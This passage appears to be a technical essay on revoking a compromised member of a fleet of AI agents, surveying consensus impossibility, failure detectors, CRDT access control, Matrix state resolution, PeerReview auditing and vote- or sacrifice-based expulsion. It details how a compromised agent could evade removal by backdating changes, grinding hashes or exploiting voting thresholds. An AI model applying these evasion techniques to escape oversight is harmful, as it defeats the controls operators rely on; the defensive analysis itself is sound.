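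The adversary can therefore take the oldest waiting message, deliver it at a moment that leaves the decision open, and repeat this forever. In the resulting run, every message arrives and no agent crashes, but no agent ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow this, because the agents must be able to decide even if any one of them is missing.

Such a run can occur in Paxos, the consensus protocol that Rapid falls back on. A proposer first asks a majority of agents to promise to ignore lower-numbered proposals, and then asks them to accept its value. Suppose proposer A obtains promises for proposal 1, but proposer B obtains promises for proposal 2 before A's request to accept arrives. The agents then refuse A's request. If A obtains promises for proposal 3 before B's request to accept arrives, they refuse B's as well. Aspnes points out that two carefully synchronised proposers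 can block each other in this way indefinitely. The agents would then never reach a decision, although Paxos would still prevent them from making contradictory ones.

### Expelling working members does not remove the obstacle

Group membership looks easier than consensus because a membership protocol can expel a slow agent and continue without it, whereas a consensus protocol has to bring every working agent to the same decision. Isis, for example, expelled members that were wrongly suspected of crashing and notified them that they had been declared dead.

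Tushar Chandra, Vassos Hadzilacos, Sam Toueg and Bernadette Charron-Bost proved in *On the Impossibility of Group Membership* (1996) that no asynchronous protocol can guarantee that a group maintains a single agreed sequence of views when members may crash. This holds even if the protocol may remove or kill working members that others wrongly suspect. An example suggests why. If A wants to expel B while B wants to expel A, the other agents must first agree which one to expel, and this is a choice between two outcomes, as in consensus.

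A result like this depends on how one defines the problem. In 1995, Emmanuelle Anceaume and colleagues examined the two most cited formal specifications of group membership. They found that one had flaws in its formalism and allowed undesirable runs, while useless protocols could satisfy the other. It is easy to write a specification that useless protocols satisfy by accident. For instance, if a specification required agreement only among agents that share a view, each agent could satisfy it by forming a group of its own. Anyone who buys or builds a membership service for a fleet should therefore check what it guarantees about progress as well as consistency.

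### Which premise to give up

If no agent could crash, the seven agents could easily agree. Each would send its opinion to the others, wait until it had all seven, and follow the majority. But this procedure stops if even one agent stays silent, and an attacker who controls G can keep it silent. Assuming that no agent will crash therefore doesn't help after a compromise.

Designers could instead assume partial synchrony, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 1988. With a suitable protocol, the adversary can prevent a decision only until delays become bounded.

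Another approach is to add a failure detector, a component that gives each agent hints about which others have crashed. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg showed that consensus is possible even if the hints are wrong for a long time. Every crashed agent must eventually be suspected permanently, the others must eventually stop suspecting at least one working agent, and a majority of the agents must keep working. Aspnes gives a simple argument for requiring a majority. If half the agents may crash, a long partition can divide the fleet into two equal halves. Neither half can tell whether the other has crashed or is merely slow, so each must eventually decide alone, and they may decide differently.

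A detector called Ω (omega) only has to name a leader. It may name different agents for a while, but it must eventually name the same working agent to everyone. Lynch and Sastry (2015), in *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors*, explain how a strong enough detector defeats the adversary in the 1985 proof. That adversary relies on the possibility of a crash at the agent where the outcome would be settled. With the detector's help, the outcome is settled at an agent that never crashes. They also prove that agents can imitate Ω using any detector that is strong enough for consensus, so no detector weaker than Ω is sufficient.

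Agents cannot build Ω in a purely asynchronous system, because they could then use it to solve consensus, which is impossible there. In practice they use timeouts, so a failure detector still depends on an assumption about time, but it confines that assumption to one component. If the detector is wrong, a protocol like Paxos may stall, but it will not produce contradictory decisions. Ω's guarantee covers only crashes, so it could settle on G as leader.

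Michael Ben-Or gave up determinism instead. In his 1983 protocol, agents vote in rounds, and an agent that sees no clear result flips a coin to choose its next vote. Runs that never end are still possible, but they have probability zero. The protocol can be slow, because if six agents flip fair coins, the chance that they all get the same result is 1 in 32.

The fleet could also relax the requirement of agreement. Albouy, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony*, give a test for problems defined only by which sets of different answers a run may produce, regardless of the agents' initial opinions. If agents may crash, a protocol exists exactly when every two allowed sets are connected by a chain of allowed sets in which, for each neighboring pair, one set contains the other. Consensus allows only {keep} and {remove}.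 Neither contains the other, so no protocol exists. If the fleet also allows {keep, remove}, which contains both, a protocol exists.

Mixed answers about who is a member would be dangerous in counting quorums, as in Raft's membership changes, but they do less harm when agents are only deciding whether to refuse G's requests.

These theorems show that no protocol can guarantee a decision in every run, not that agreement usually fails. With one proposer and a responsive majority, Paxos finishes within four message delays. It runs forever only if messages keep arriving in exactly the order that prevents a decision, which is unlikely to last long on an ordinary network. An attacker who can delay selected messages is closer to the adversary in the proof, so attempts to agree will probably fail more often when a fleet is under attack than in normal operation.

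### Two situations that R cannot tell apart

The enforcement points have a different problem, which remains even if the six honest agents agree immediately. Suppose a partition cuts R off from A to F at 11:55, but G can still reach it. Two runs are possible:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What A does at 12:00 | Nothing, because G is working normally | Revokes G's permission to push |
| What R receives from A to F after 11:55 | Nothing | Nothing |
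| What R receives at 12:05 | A push from G with a valid signature and grant | The same push from G |
| What R should do | Accept | Refuse |

R has the same information in both runs, so it must make the same choice in both. If it accepts the push, it accepts a revoked agent in run 2, and if it refuses, it turns away a legitimate agent in run 1. Waiting for the link to return means refusing for as long as the partition lasts.

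None of the ways around the 1985 theorem helps here. If R accepts at random with probability p, it wrongly accepts with probability p in run 2 and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p in run 1, so the two error rates always add up to 1. R could use a failure detector to learn that it has lost contact with the fleet, but it has lost contact in both runs, so this doesn't help R distinguish them. Partial synchrony helps only after the partition has ended.

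Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a more general result in a 2002 paper (listed in Lynch, *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, 2025). They showed that a service that stores shared data cannot both answer every request during a partition and always return the latest value. *GUARDTs* (2026), a paper on access control for replicated data, cites a related proof that file systems designed to keep working during partitions cannot enforce the standard permission rules of Unix-like systems without a single order for all operations.

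The fleet can still choose in advance whether R should risk wrongly accepting a request or wrongly refusing it. R could keep accepting requests to read public documentation but refuse pushes. Or it could accept pushes only until a fixed time, as it does when permissions are leases, which limits how long it can keep accepting a revoked agent. Under either rule, R wrongly accepts fewer requests but wrongly refuses more.

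### Why a deny list can need consensus when an allow list does not

Even while R, P and the agents are in contact, they may need to coordinate to keep a shared list of permissions. *The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects* (Frey, Gestin and Raynal, 2023) compares allow lists, which name the parties that have access, with deny lists, which name those that have lost it.

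They measured the coordination each list requires by its consensus number. This is the largest number of processes that could reach consensus using the list together with ordinary shared storage, however many of them crash. An object with consensus number 1 gives no help in reaching consensus. Both lists have three operations:

- **Append** adds an entry, which grants access on an allow list and revokes it on a deny list.
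- **Prove** tests whether the list permits access. Successful proofs go on a shared record.
- **Read** returns that record, including who made each proof.

The allow list has consensus number 1, and processes can implement it with ordinary reads and writes. The deny list has consensus number k, where k is the number of processes that may carry out proofs. Frey and colleagues attribute the difference to one property of their deny list, anti-flickering, which means that once a proof about an entry has failed, every later proof about that entry must fail too.

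An allow list does not need this property. If D has just received a permission and R accepts its first request, refuses the second and accepts the third, D is delayed but nobody gains access they shouldn't have. The same sequence after a revocation would let G back in.

The proof shows how processes could use a deny list to reach consensus. Suppose A, B and C each propose a value. Each of them takes these steps:

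1. It publishes its value.
2. It tries to prove that a particular entry, say 0, is not on the deny list.
3. It adds 0 to the list and repeats the proof until it fails.
4. It reads the record of successful proofs.
5. It applies a fixed rule to choose one name from the record, such as the first in alphabetical order, and adopts the value that process published.

Anti-flickering means that once a proof fails, no later proof can succeed. The record is therefore final by the time anyone reads it, so everyone chooses the same name. The record can't be empty, because someone must have proved access before the first process added 0 to the list.

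This argument needs the shared record as well as anti-flickering. A design in *Auditable Shared Objects* (Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2025) separates the two more clearly. Each process has its own register, a storage cell that only it can write, which initially contains "true". To revoke access, a process writes "false" in its register. To check access, a process reads the others' registers and refuses if any contains "false" or if it has revoked access itself. No register ever changes back, so once a check has failed, no later check can succeed. Revoking and checking use only ordinary reads and writes. The design needs more powerful registers, which log who has read them, only to record exactly which checks succeeded.

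A deny list without the record can therefore have the anti-flickering property without consensus. R must keep refusing G once it has started, but it can ensure this by itself if it keeps the denial on disk. R and P need consensus only if they must also agree on a final, exact record of the requests that succeeded before the revocation. That record would help in working out what the attacker did, but R and P can refuse G without waiting for it.

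Even when the record is necessary, the whole fleet does not have to take part. If only R and P carry out the checks, k is 2 whether the fleet has seven agents or a thousand. Frey and colleagues similarly suggest that in Sovrin, an identity system that keeps its revocation list on a blockchain, consensus between the user and the party checking the credential would be enough.

An allow list that permits removals has the same problem as a deny list. Putting everyone on the allow list at the start and removing G later has the same effect as adding G to a deny list. Frey and colleagues show that an allow list with removals needs anti-flickering and has the same consensus number as a deny list. An allow list has an advantage only for adding permissions.

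These results also assume shared storage that every process can always reach. Agents on a network can imitate such storage by keeping copies on several machines, but a majority of those machines must respond. If R cannot reach a majority, it cannot read the registers and again has to choose between the two errors.

### Changing the membership without consensus

*Dynamic Atomic Storage Without Consensus*, by Marcos Aguilera, Idit Keidar, Dahlia Malkhi and Alexander Shraer, showed that a group can change which machines hold its shared data without consensus, though many researchers had long believed consensus was necessary. The paper's algorithm, DynaStore, lets members read and write shared storage while others join and leave, even in an asynchronous system.

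DynaStore represents a view as a set of changes. If B proposes removing G while C proposes removing E, the agents can combine the proposals, in either order, into a view without G or E. Members post proposed changes to each view in a shared place. Two agents that look there may find different sets of changes, but if both find any, their sets have at least one in common. This prevents the agents from following completely separate sequences of views. To read or write data, an agent contacts a majority of each view it passes through until it finds a view to which nobody has posted a further change.

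Removal is permanent in DynaStore, because adding the same member again does not cancel it. That suits an agent expelled after a compromise. However, DynaStore assumes that members fail only by crashing, so it offers no protection if G posts changes of its own. Its operations are certain to finish only if the number of membership changes is finite and a majority of members keeps working, with members awaiting removal counted as failed. In a fleet of seven with nobody joining, at most three agents may have crashed or be awaiting removal at any time.

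DynaStore lets agents read and write shared data, but reading and writing alone cannot settle every competition between them. If B and C both read that £100 remains in the budget, both may try to spend it. Frey and colleagues cite a proof by Rachid Guerraoui and others that an account from which k processes can withdraw has consensus number k, so an account with one owner has consensus number 1. The fleet could therefore avoid needing consensus on payments by giving each agent a separate budget, though one agent might then run out while another has plenty.

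Some work doesn't require agreement on membership. Iamnitchi and Foster, in *A Problem-Specific Fault-Tolerance Mechanism for Asynchronous, Distributed Systems*, describe computers that divide a large search among themselves. They cite a proof that such systems cannot guarantee consistent views of membership, and they spread membership information by gossip instead. Each computer keeps its own list of members and its own table of finished subproblems. If it runs out of work, it picks a subproblem that seems unfinished and solves it. Two computers may solve the same subproblem, which wastes time but doesn't affect the answer. A fleet could search its code for faults this way, but it should not pay invoices this way, because two agents might pay the same one.

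DynaStore requires the number of membership changes to be finite, which is awkward for a fleet that constantly starts and stops agents. *Store-Collect in the Presence of Continuous Churn* (2020), by Hagit Attiya, Sweta Kumari, Archit Somani and Jennifer Welch, gives an algorithm that allows membership to keep changing forever. Each member can store a value and collect the latest values from the others, which would be enough to share lists of revocations. The algorithm does limit the rate of change. In any period as long as the longest message delay, joins and departures together may not exceed a fixed fraction of the current membership. The members don't need to know how long that delay is.

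That fraction can be as high as 0.04 if no more than 1% of the members have crashed. With no joins or departures, the algorithm tolerates crashes of up to 21% of the members. For a fleet of 100, a fraction of 0.04 allows four changes per period, with one crashed member. For a fleet of seven, 4% is less than one agent, so the guarantee does not cover even the removal of G. The researchers proved these limits only for their own algorithm, and another might do better. But the limits suggest that a design like DynaStore, which allows larger changes as long as they eventually stop, suits a small fleet better.

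## Conflicting revocations without agreement

DynaStore avoids consensus but still depends on a responsive majority and on members that fail only by crashing. Some collaboration software requires neither. Each replica, a machine with a copy of the shared records, accepts correctly signed changes as they arrive and computes the resulting state on its own. Replicas that hold the same changes must end in the same state, whatever order they arrived in.

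Researchers call data structures with this property conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and Local-First Access Control*, work on CRDTs long ignored the question of which participants may change the data. Without a central server, the list of authorised users has to be a CRDT too and has to withstand members who try to manipulate it.

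Such systems don't contradict the 1985 impossibility theorem, because they give up the requirement that a decision never changes. R can refuse G as soon as it receives a revocation, even if it can reach nobody else, but a later message may cause it to accept G again.

### Changes that name their predecessors

A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash. In a hash graph, each change contains the hashes of the latest changes its author had seen. Those changes contain the hashes of their own predecessors, so a single hash identifies a change and the whole history behind it. Some papers call this structure an event graph, a HashDAG or a hash chronicle.

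Suppose the seven agents, R and P keep a hash graph of who belongs to the fleet, and that any member may admit or remove any other. An agent makes a change in three steps:

1. It writes down the action and names the earlier change that gives it the authority to act.
2. It adds the hashes of the newest changes in its own copy of the graph.
3. It signs the result and sends it to the others.

A recipient checks the signature on a new change and requests any missing predecessors that the change names. The recipient stores the change only if its predecessors authorise the author to make it.

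The links record which changes happened before which others, as vector clocks do for messages, but they are harder to falsify. If G altered an old change, its hash would no longer match the one recorded in later changes. *GUARDTs* explains that a link proves one change came before another, because an author can name only changes that already exist. However, G can still leave out a change it has seen, so a missing link doesn't prove that G hadn't seen the change.

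If G sends one change to A and a conflicting one to B, every honest member's copy will contain both once A and B exchange what they hold. *To the Best of Knowledge and Belief* (Jacob and Hartenstein, 2025) concludes that this form of access control tolerates any number of Byzantine members, while access control based on consensus tolerates fewer than a third. The result requires that honest members can eventually communicate, and it guarantees only that their copies will match. Six compromised agents could still remove the only honest agent, and every copy would record the removal.

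### Three conflicts in one small graph

The following changes are enough to produce the difficult cases:

| Change | Author | Action | Predecessor it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | The fleet's owner | Makes A to G members | None |
| a1 | A | Removes G | s |
| g1 | G | Removes A | s |
| g2 | G | Admits H, an accomplice | s |

In the first case, A and G remove each other, so the graph contains s, a1 and g1. Both removals are valid given their predecessors, because s makes A and G members. If each service applied changes as they arrived, R could receive a1 first, remove G, and then ignore g1 because G was no longer a member, while P could receive g1 first, remove A, and ignore a1. The two services would then hold the same graph but disagree permanently about who is a member, so they need a rule that depends only on the graph.

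In the second case, G admits H before it learns of its own removal, and the graph contains s, a1 and g2. H can now push code or admit more accomplices, and each of these changes cites g2 as its authority. G could also attack the other members during this interval. *Practical Insights on Matrix from Decentralized Systems Theory* (2025), a conference talk, gives the example of Alice banning Bob from a chat room while Bob bans everyone else.

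The third case is called backdating. G receives a1, waits a week, and then signs g2, listing only s as a predecessor, as if it had never seen a1.

The graph contains s, a1 and g2, as in the second case. The two cases differ only in when G signed g2, which the graph doesn't reliably record. G could write a time on the change, but G would choose that time itself. Any program that reads only the graph must therefore treat both cases the same way. The late arrival of g2 doesn't show when G signed it either, because an agent that had been offline for a week would send the same change just as late. Jacob and Hartenstein make this argument using the example of a health insurer that tries to alter a patient's records after losing access.

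Evidence from other members can sometimes show that a change is old. If a1 named g2 as a predecessor, everyone would know that G had admitted H before A signed the removal. But the absence of such a link doesn't prove that G backdated g2, and a compromised F could supply false evidence by backdating a change that names g2.

The fleet therefore has to treat delayed and backdated changes alike. If it accepts both, G can evade its removal at any time, and if it rejects both, it discards some honest work.

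### Four rules and how to exploit them

Designers have several ways to settle such conflicts:

| Rule | After A and G remove each other | After A removes G while G admits H |
|---|---|---|
| Removal wins | No clear result, since each removal cancels the other | H is out |
| The senior member wins | The junior of the two is out | H is out only if A is senior to G |
| Both are removed | A and G are out | H is out |
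| Fixed tie-break, such as the lower hash | The author of the change with the higher hash is out | H is out only if a1 has the lower hash |

If removal wins, a1 cancels every change by G that isn't among a1's direct or indirect predecessors, so G gains nothing by backdating an admission. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein, 2026) calls this property revocation safety, which means that if the group would refuse a change now, it must also refuse the same change with any earlier set of predecessors. But the rule also cancels changes by agents that did nothing wrong. Suppose A removes C because the supplier's contract has ended, while C is offline and recording a legitimate change. The fleet discards C's change and anything that depends on it.

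However, an attacker can backdate removals as well as admissions. Suppose C is also compromised. After A removes G in a1, C signs a removal of A that names g2 but not a1. This cancels a1, because a1 now counts as concurrent with the removal of A. G and H are members again. Jacob and colleagues describe this anomaly, in which a later revocation revives a change that an earlier one had cancelled. They attribute it to letting revocations act on concurrent changes, which they consider necessary to defeat backdating. B could remove G and H again, but C could then cancel those removals by backdating a removal of B.

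Ranking the members settles the conflict between A and G whenever one outranks the other. If rank follows the order of admission, G also gains little by admitting a thousand accomplices, because they all rank below the existing members. However, lower-ranked members cannot remove a compromised senior member, which can also backdate a change to cancel a justified removal by a junior member and the work that followed from that removal.

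A rule that removes both agents lets G remove A in return, by waiting for a1 and then signing g1 with s as its predecessor. If A, B and C all remove G as a precaution, G can remove all three the same way, so under this rule it is better for only one agent to sign. The rule also removes two honest agents that wrongly suspect and revoke each other. Ink & Switch, an independent research lab, raised the case of a document whose only two administrators revoke each other. If both lose their rights, nobody is left to manage the document.

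G can manipulate a tie-break by hash by adding a meaningless number to g1 and varying it until the hash is low enough to win. If hashes behave like random numbers, the best of n attempts beats A's single hash with probability n/(n + 1). With 999 attempts, which a computer can make in about a second, G wins 99.9% of the time. Between two honest agents, the rule picks a winner by chance and may undo the better-justified removal.

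Real systems often combine these rules. In Jacob and Hartenstein's model, the designer chooses a list of priorities, such as putting revocations before other changes, and then members with more permissions before those with fewer. Such a list probably has to end with a tie-break, but the tie-break should decide as few conflicts as possible.

### Matrix and its 2025 revision

Matrix, an open system for group chat, applies these ideas. Jacob and Hartenstein put its public network at more than 100 million users on more than 100,000 servers. Each chat room's history is a hash graph, and each member has a power level. A member can act only against members with a lower level, so two administrators with the same level cannot ban each other.

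Before storing a change, each server checks whether the change's own predecessors authorise it. This decision is final because the predecessors never change. To work out the room's current state, the server puts all the changes in one order and replays them, skipping any that lack authority at that point. Matrix calls this state resolution. The decision to apply or skip a change is never final, because a newly received revocation can take an earlier place in the order and cancel a change the server has already applied.

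In Jacob and Hartenstein's model, a change can lose its authority only because of a revocation. In practice, Matrix rooms sometimes returned to an older state when nobody had revoked anything. In one GitHub report, *Yet another case of state reset in State Resolution v2*, a server operator found 51 membership records reset, although the last change to the room's state was about two hours old. The operator suspected that the rule on who could join had been reset first, which would have invalidated the memberships.

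The fault was in how the old algorithm merged branches of the graph. It started from the settings on which the branches agreed and replayed only the disputed changes, so it could check a change against permissions from a different point in the room's history. As *State Res v2.1* explains, the August 2025 revision starts from an empty state. It also replays the changes between the disputed ones.

The old algorithm was a security problem as well as a nuisance, because a malicious server could deliberately cause a reset and restore an earlier membership list. The server could not use the fault to read messages, and the maintainers knew of no attacks. Jacob and colleagues argue that formal verification could have caught the fault early. The revision prevented the most common resets, but the maintainers did not claim that it prevented all of them.

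The accompanying specification, *Room Version 12*, also gives a room's creators an infinite power level. This was partly an acknowledgement that a creator's server could already control a room by backdating changes, even after the creator had left or given up administrative rights. The specification makes the room's identifier the hash of its first event, so nobody can substitute a different creator.

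A fleet that copied this design would depend permanently on whoever signed s. If an attacker stole the signer's key, the honest agents would have to start a new graph and persuade R and P to use it.

### Designs that limit who can revoke whom

In *GUARDTs*, an agent can revoke only the grants it made and those that descend from them. It cannot revoke the permission of the agent that authorised it, so mutual revocation cannot arise between the two. As in Matrix, the initial authority is permanent.

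In the paper's example, Alice owns a travel plan and Eve is an engineer whose tablet is stolen. When Alice revokes Eve's access, she has seen Eve's first update but not the second. Under the removal-wins rule for changes to data, the first update remains because Alice's revocation lists it as a predecessor, and the second disappears from every honest copy.

*GUARDTs* also avoids the revival anomaly, because no later change can cancel a valid revocation. A replica may still reverse an acceptance when it learns of a revocation, but a rejection made for this reason is final. For a fleet, final rejections are more useful than final acceptances, because R never has to readmit a cancelled push.

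The same definitions also allow sabotage. G granted push access to D, and it can revoke that grant with a backdated change that names none of D's work. Every push D made under G's grant then loses its authority. G can do this even after A has revoked G's own permission, because the test for a valid revocation doesn't check whether the author's authority is still in force. D can protect itself by citing its grant from B instead, but it has to choose between the two because a push can cite only one grant.

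p2panda, a toolkit for applications that work without a central server, removes both members by default. If two managers remove each other, both removals take effect, and any other concurrent actions by either manager become invalid. So do all operations that depend on those actions. Readmitting a removed member doesn't restore its cancelled actions. Developers can replace these rules with their own. p2panda promises that all copies of the group eventually match, but it sets no time after which an old-looking operation can no longer change the result. Its developers also warn that its programming interface is not yet stable.

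Ink & Switch's *Keyhive* adds access control to collaborative documents by combining delegated permissions, a CRDT for managing groups, and encryption. Its revocations need no coordination. The designers recognised mutual revocation and backdating as problems from the start, and released the code as a "pre-alpha" for people who wanted to examine it. Jacob and colleagues note that Keyhive, like Matrix, has an informal specification and a formally unverified implementation.

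Their own verification is still far from complete. They used a computer to check three simplified algorithms, and only one of them allows revocation. In that one, only the group's creator can revoke permissions, and nobody can grant new ones after the group is set up. The proof covers backdating but excludes the conflict between A and G.

### Acting before a decision is final

A change of verdict does the least harm when a replica can undo what it did in the meantime. If R accepts a push from H and then learns of a1, it can restore the earlier code if nobody has deployed the new code. But P cannot recall a payment by deleting it from the graph. Jacob and Hartenstein compare this kind of access control to offline cash machines, where the bank allows withdrawals and checks for overdrafts later. The bank can pursue its customer for the money, but a fleet may have no similar remedy against an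 attacker.

The fleet could make the record final by having a quorum sign the current state of the graph. Replicas would then reject any new change that didn't list the signed state among its predecessors. This would stop agents from backdating changes to before the signing, but it would require agreement again, and an agent that had been offline would have to resubmit its work. It seems reasonable to require a quorum's signature for payments and to accept provisional decisions for changes that R can reverse.

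### New keys for the remaining members

If G has the key that encrypts the fleet's notes, it could still read them after other agents stop sending them to it. It could intercept a copy on the network or get one from an agent that hasn't yet received a1. So when the fleet removes a member, it has to create a new key and give it only to the remaining members.

In *Key Agreement for Decentralized Secure Group Messaging with Strong Security Guarantees* (2021), Matthew Weidner, Martin Kleppmann and colleagues designed a protocol that, unlike earlier ones, does not rely on a central server to order membership changes. Member A generates a fresh secret, encrypts it separately for members B to F, and sends it to them. The members use it to derive new keys for later messages. The protocol provides post-compromise security, meaning a group can recover its secrecy after an attacker has stolen a member's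 keys. It leaves the rule for conflicting membership changes to a separate function, so a fleet would still have to choose that rule.

Concurrent removals make it harder to change keys. Suppose A removes G while B removes F. Because neither knows about the other's decision, A sends its new secret to F, and B sends its own to G. The fleet could derive one key from both secrets, which neither F nor G could compute alone. But an attacker that controls both could compute it, so an agent that has seen both removals must send a third secret to A, B, C, D and E only. Until then, the remaining agents should withhold anything sensitive.

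Ink & Switch's *Group Key Agreement with BeeKEM* describes Keyhive's own protocol for this purpose. It must handle concurrent membership changes and people who work offline for long periods. Keyhive also links its keys so that access to one part of a document's history gives access to the parts before it. This lets a new member read the earlier history, but a removed member can also still decrypt any old material it manages to obtain.

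Changing keys cannot make G forget what it has read, so *GUARDTs* treats reading differently from writing. A removed agent may still receive data written before or concurrently with its removal, and loses access only to data whose author already knew of the revocation. A stricter rule could not be enforced, because an author who hadn't yet heard of the revocation might already have sent the data. A compromised member that remains in the group can abuse the rule by copying a new note into a backdated change, which honest agents would then be willing to send to G, but it could also send G the note directly.

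If the old notes contained the password for P, the fleet must change both that password and the key to the notes. B should post the new password only after it has received both a1 and the new key.

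## Who may expel an agent

A hash graph can prove that A signed the removal of G, but not that A had a good reason. The rules for settling conflicting removals don't depend on the reasons for them, so if G is compromised and removes A, that removal counts as much as A's removal of G. The fleet also needs a rule for what evidence A must produce, or how many other agents must support the removal, before R and P refuse G.

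Some evidence can convince everyone. If G signs two contradictory statements, A can show both to any agent or service, and nobody has to trust A. If G starts ordering unusual payments, the others can only suspect G, because an honest agent might have had a reason to order them. *Suicide for the Common Good*, by Clulow and Moore, describes a case in between. Two agents that share a secret key can use it to authenticate messages to each other. If G sends A a false message this way, A knows that G wrote it but can't prove this to B, because A could have written it with the same key.

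### Proof that anyone can check

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system that produces evidence any member can verify. Every agent keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives, and a few other agents act as its witnesses. If C and D are G's witnesses, the system works as follows:

1. G numbers each log entry and computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash, so each hash covers the whole log up to that point.
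2. With every message, G sends a signed copy of the entry's number and hash. The recipient logs the message and replies with a signed number and hash of its own. Each side can then prove that the other logged the message.
3. Recipients forward G's signed hashes to C and D, which ask G for the log entries they cover. If the entries do not produce those hashes, G has altered its log or kept more than one.
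4. C and D feed the recorded inputs into their own copy of the software G should be running. If the outputs differ from those in the log, G has broken the protocol.

Suppose G tells A that £100 remains in the budget and tells B that £500 remains, and records each statement as entry 12 of a separate log. A and B then hold signed hashes for entry 12 that don't match. A witness that receives both can prove to R and P that G is faulty.

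If G stops answering, the others can only suspect it, because the network may be at fault. They avoid G until it answers and then drop the suspicion. Haeberlen and colleagues prove that correct members never convict one another and that any suspicion between them eventually ends. Their earlier paper, *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, presents this kind of detection as a way to settle disputes between two members that accuse each other.

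In one test of PeerReview, three nodes of an email system falsely denied that a stored object existed. The other nodes had proof against them after the first false answer, and the system made new copies elsewhere. However, with five witnesses per node, the checking raised average traffic in the email system from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. File servers with two witnesses each lost about two-thirds of their capacity, although they could avoid most of this loss during short bursts by postponing the checks. Two witnesses per agent would be enough for a fleet of seven with at most two compromised agents, because at least one of G's witnesses would then be honest.

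Replaying a log works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. The fleet could record the model's replies as inputs and replay only the software around it. This would reveal that G's software had skipped a spending limit, but not that G's model had approved a false invoice, because the witnesses would take the approval as given. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, giving the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. There may therefore be no proof if hostile input has misled only G's model.

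Proof can also come too late, because the system detects a fault only after it has affected a correct member. Haeberlen and colleagues concede that detecting faults afterwards isn't enough for irreversible actions such as dispensing cash. The same applies to payments through P.

### Counting accusations

If A has no proof of its suspicion, the fleet can check whether other agents share it. *On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks* (Chan, Gligor and colleagues, 2005) describes a voting scheme for small wireless devices that an attacker may capture. The paper rules out public-key signatures as too demanding for such devices, and proof is harder to obtain without them. The network removes a device once t of the devices eligible to vote on it have voted against it. Chan and colleagues accept that t compromised devices can remove an honest one, because the network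 cannot distinguish this from t honest devices removing a compromised one.

The threshold therefore has to be higher than the number of compromised agents, but no higher than the number of honest agents that notice the misbehaviour. The table shows the possible thresholds when an attacker controls F and G and both vote against D, an honest agent. The last column assumes that each of the other four honest agents independently has a 5% chance of wrongly voting against D.

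| Votes required | Can F and G expel D by themselves? | Honest witnesses required to expel G | Chance that D is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | No | 3 | 18.5% |
| 4 | No | 4 | 1.4% |
| 5 | No | 5 | 0.05% |

With a threshold of three, F and G can get an honest agent expelled if just one other honest agent makes a mistake. A threshold of five almost rules out a wrongful expulsion, but then all five honest agents have to notice G's misbehavior before G can be expelled. Clulow and Moore point out that an attacker can exploit the threshold by misbehaving in front of fewer witnesses than it requires. With a threshold of three, G could cheat A and B indefinitely as long as nobody else saw it.

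A and B could tell C what they saw, but if C votes based on their report, F and G can win C's vote against D in the same way. Chan and colleagues avoid this by letting devices start a vote only over events that all the target's neighbours can observe, but few of an agent's actions are that visible. The 5% figures are also unlikely to be independent for language-model agents, because one false document can mislead several of them.

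Another problem is that votes never expired in an earlier version of the scheme, so mistaken votes could add up and expel an honest device. Chan and colleagues give the example of devices that each cast a mistaken vote about once a month. With a threshold of three votes, an honest device would last less than three months on average. Their 2005 protocol therefore divides voting into sessions that close after a fixed time, and discards the votes if too few arrive. The protocol assumes that an attacker cannot block or significantly delay messages between honest devices. In a fleet spread across the internet, an attacker could save G by delaying C's vote until the session had closed.

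The protocol also relies on a central base station to remove false accusers, which neighbours report if they keep starting votes that fail. A fleet could instead ignore an agent's accusations after, say, three have failed. But F could still make three false accusations, and an honest agent that was the only witness to G's misbehaviour would lose its right to accuse.

### Accusers that give up their own membership

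Clulow and Moore's alternative, which they call suicide, needs only one honest witness. If agent A sees G misbehave, A signs a note naming itself and G and sends it to everyone. Each recipient checks the signature and then blocks both agents. This is fast because nobody has to collect votes, and it discourages false accusations because a dishonest agent F can remove A only by giving up its own membership.

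Suicide notes also limit the damage that compromised agents can do. With a voting threshold of two, F and G could expel all five honest agents, one after another, but with suicide notes they can remove only two, because each note also removes its sender. If honest agents accuse only compromised ones, at least three of the five honest agents remain, whichever side acts first. But if four of the seven agents are compromised, they can remove all three honest agents and still have one member left.

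Clulow and Moore recommend the strategy only when there is no proof that everyone can check, since with proof nobody needs to make a sacrifice. The attacker must also gain less from removing an honest member than from keeping a compromised one, which requires members to be of similar value. If A is the only agent that can approve a release, an attacker would give up F to remove it. Finally, the honest members must share a common interest. The supplier that runs C has little reason to sacrifice it to protect the repository owner's agents.

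The deterrent fails if attackers care little about losing members. If the attacker can replace F within seconds and get the replacement admitted, it can remove another honest agent each time. Easy readmission also helps honest agents, because A's owner could restart it with a new key. How much an accuser loses therefore depends on how hard it is to get back in. Making readmission harder deters attackers, but it also makes honest agents less likely to accuse.

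*New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) describes how an attacker might abuse the scheme through a "flypaper attack", in which G misbehaves in front of everyone so that several honest agents sacrifice themselves at once. To prevent this, each accuser waits a random time before sending its note, and if several notes name G, only the one with the earliest timestamp counts. An accuser could backdate its note, but the only effect would be that it leaves in another accuser's place. In a simulation of 1,000 wireless nodes, resolving two simultaneous notes took about 50% more work than handling one, and most further notes added less.

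Partitions are harder to handle. If G misbehaves in each part of a divided network, the network can lose one honest agent per part. G can also send a note naming A to one part and a note naming B to another. Moore and colleagues suggest restoring all but the first sacrificed agent once the network reconnects. If G has named both A and B, the fleet could go further by readmitting both and expelling only G. An honest agent signs only one note, so two notes from G naming different agents prove that G is dishonest. However, Moore and colleagues warn that every scheme they compare becomes more complex once removals are reversible.

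### When agents would rather let others accuse

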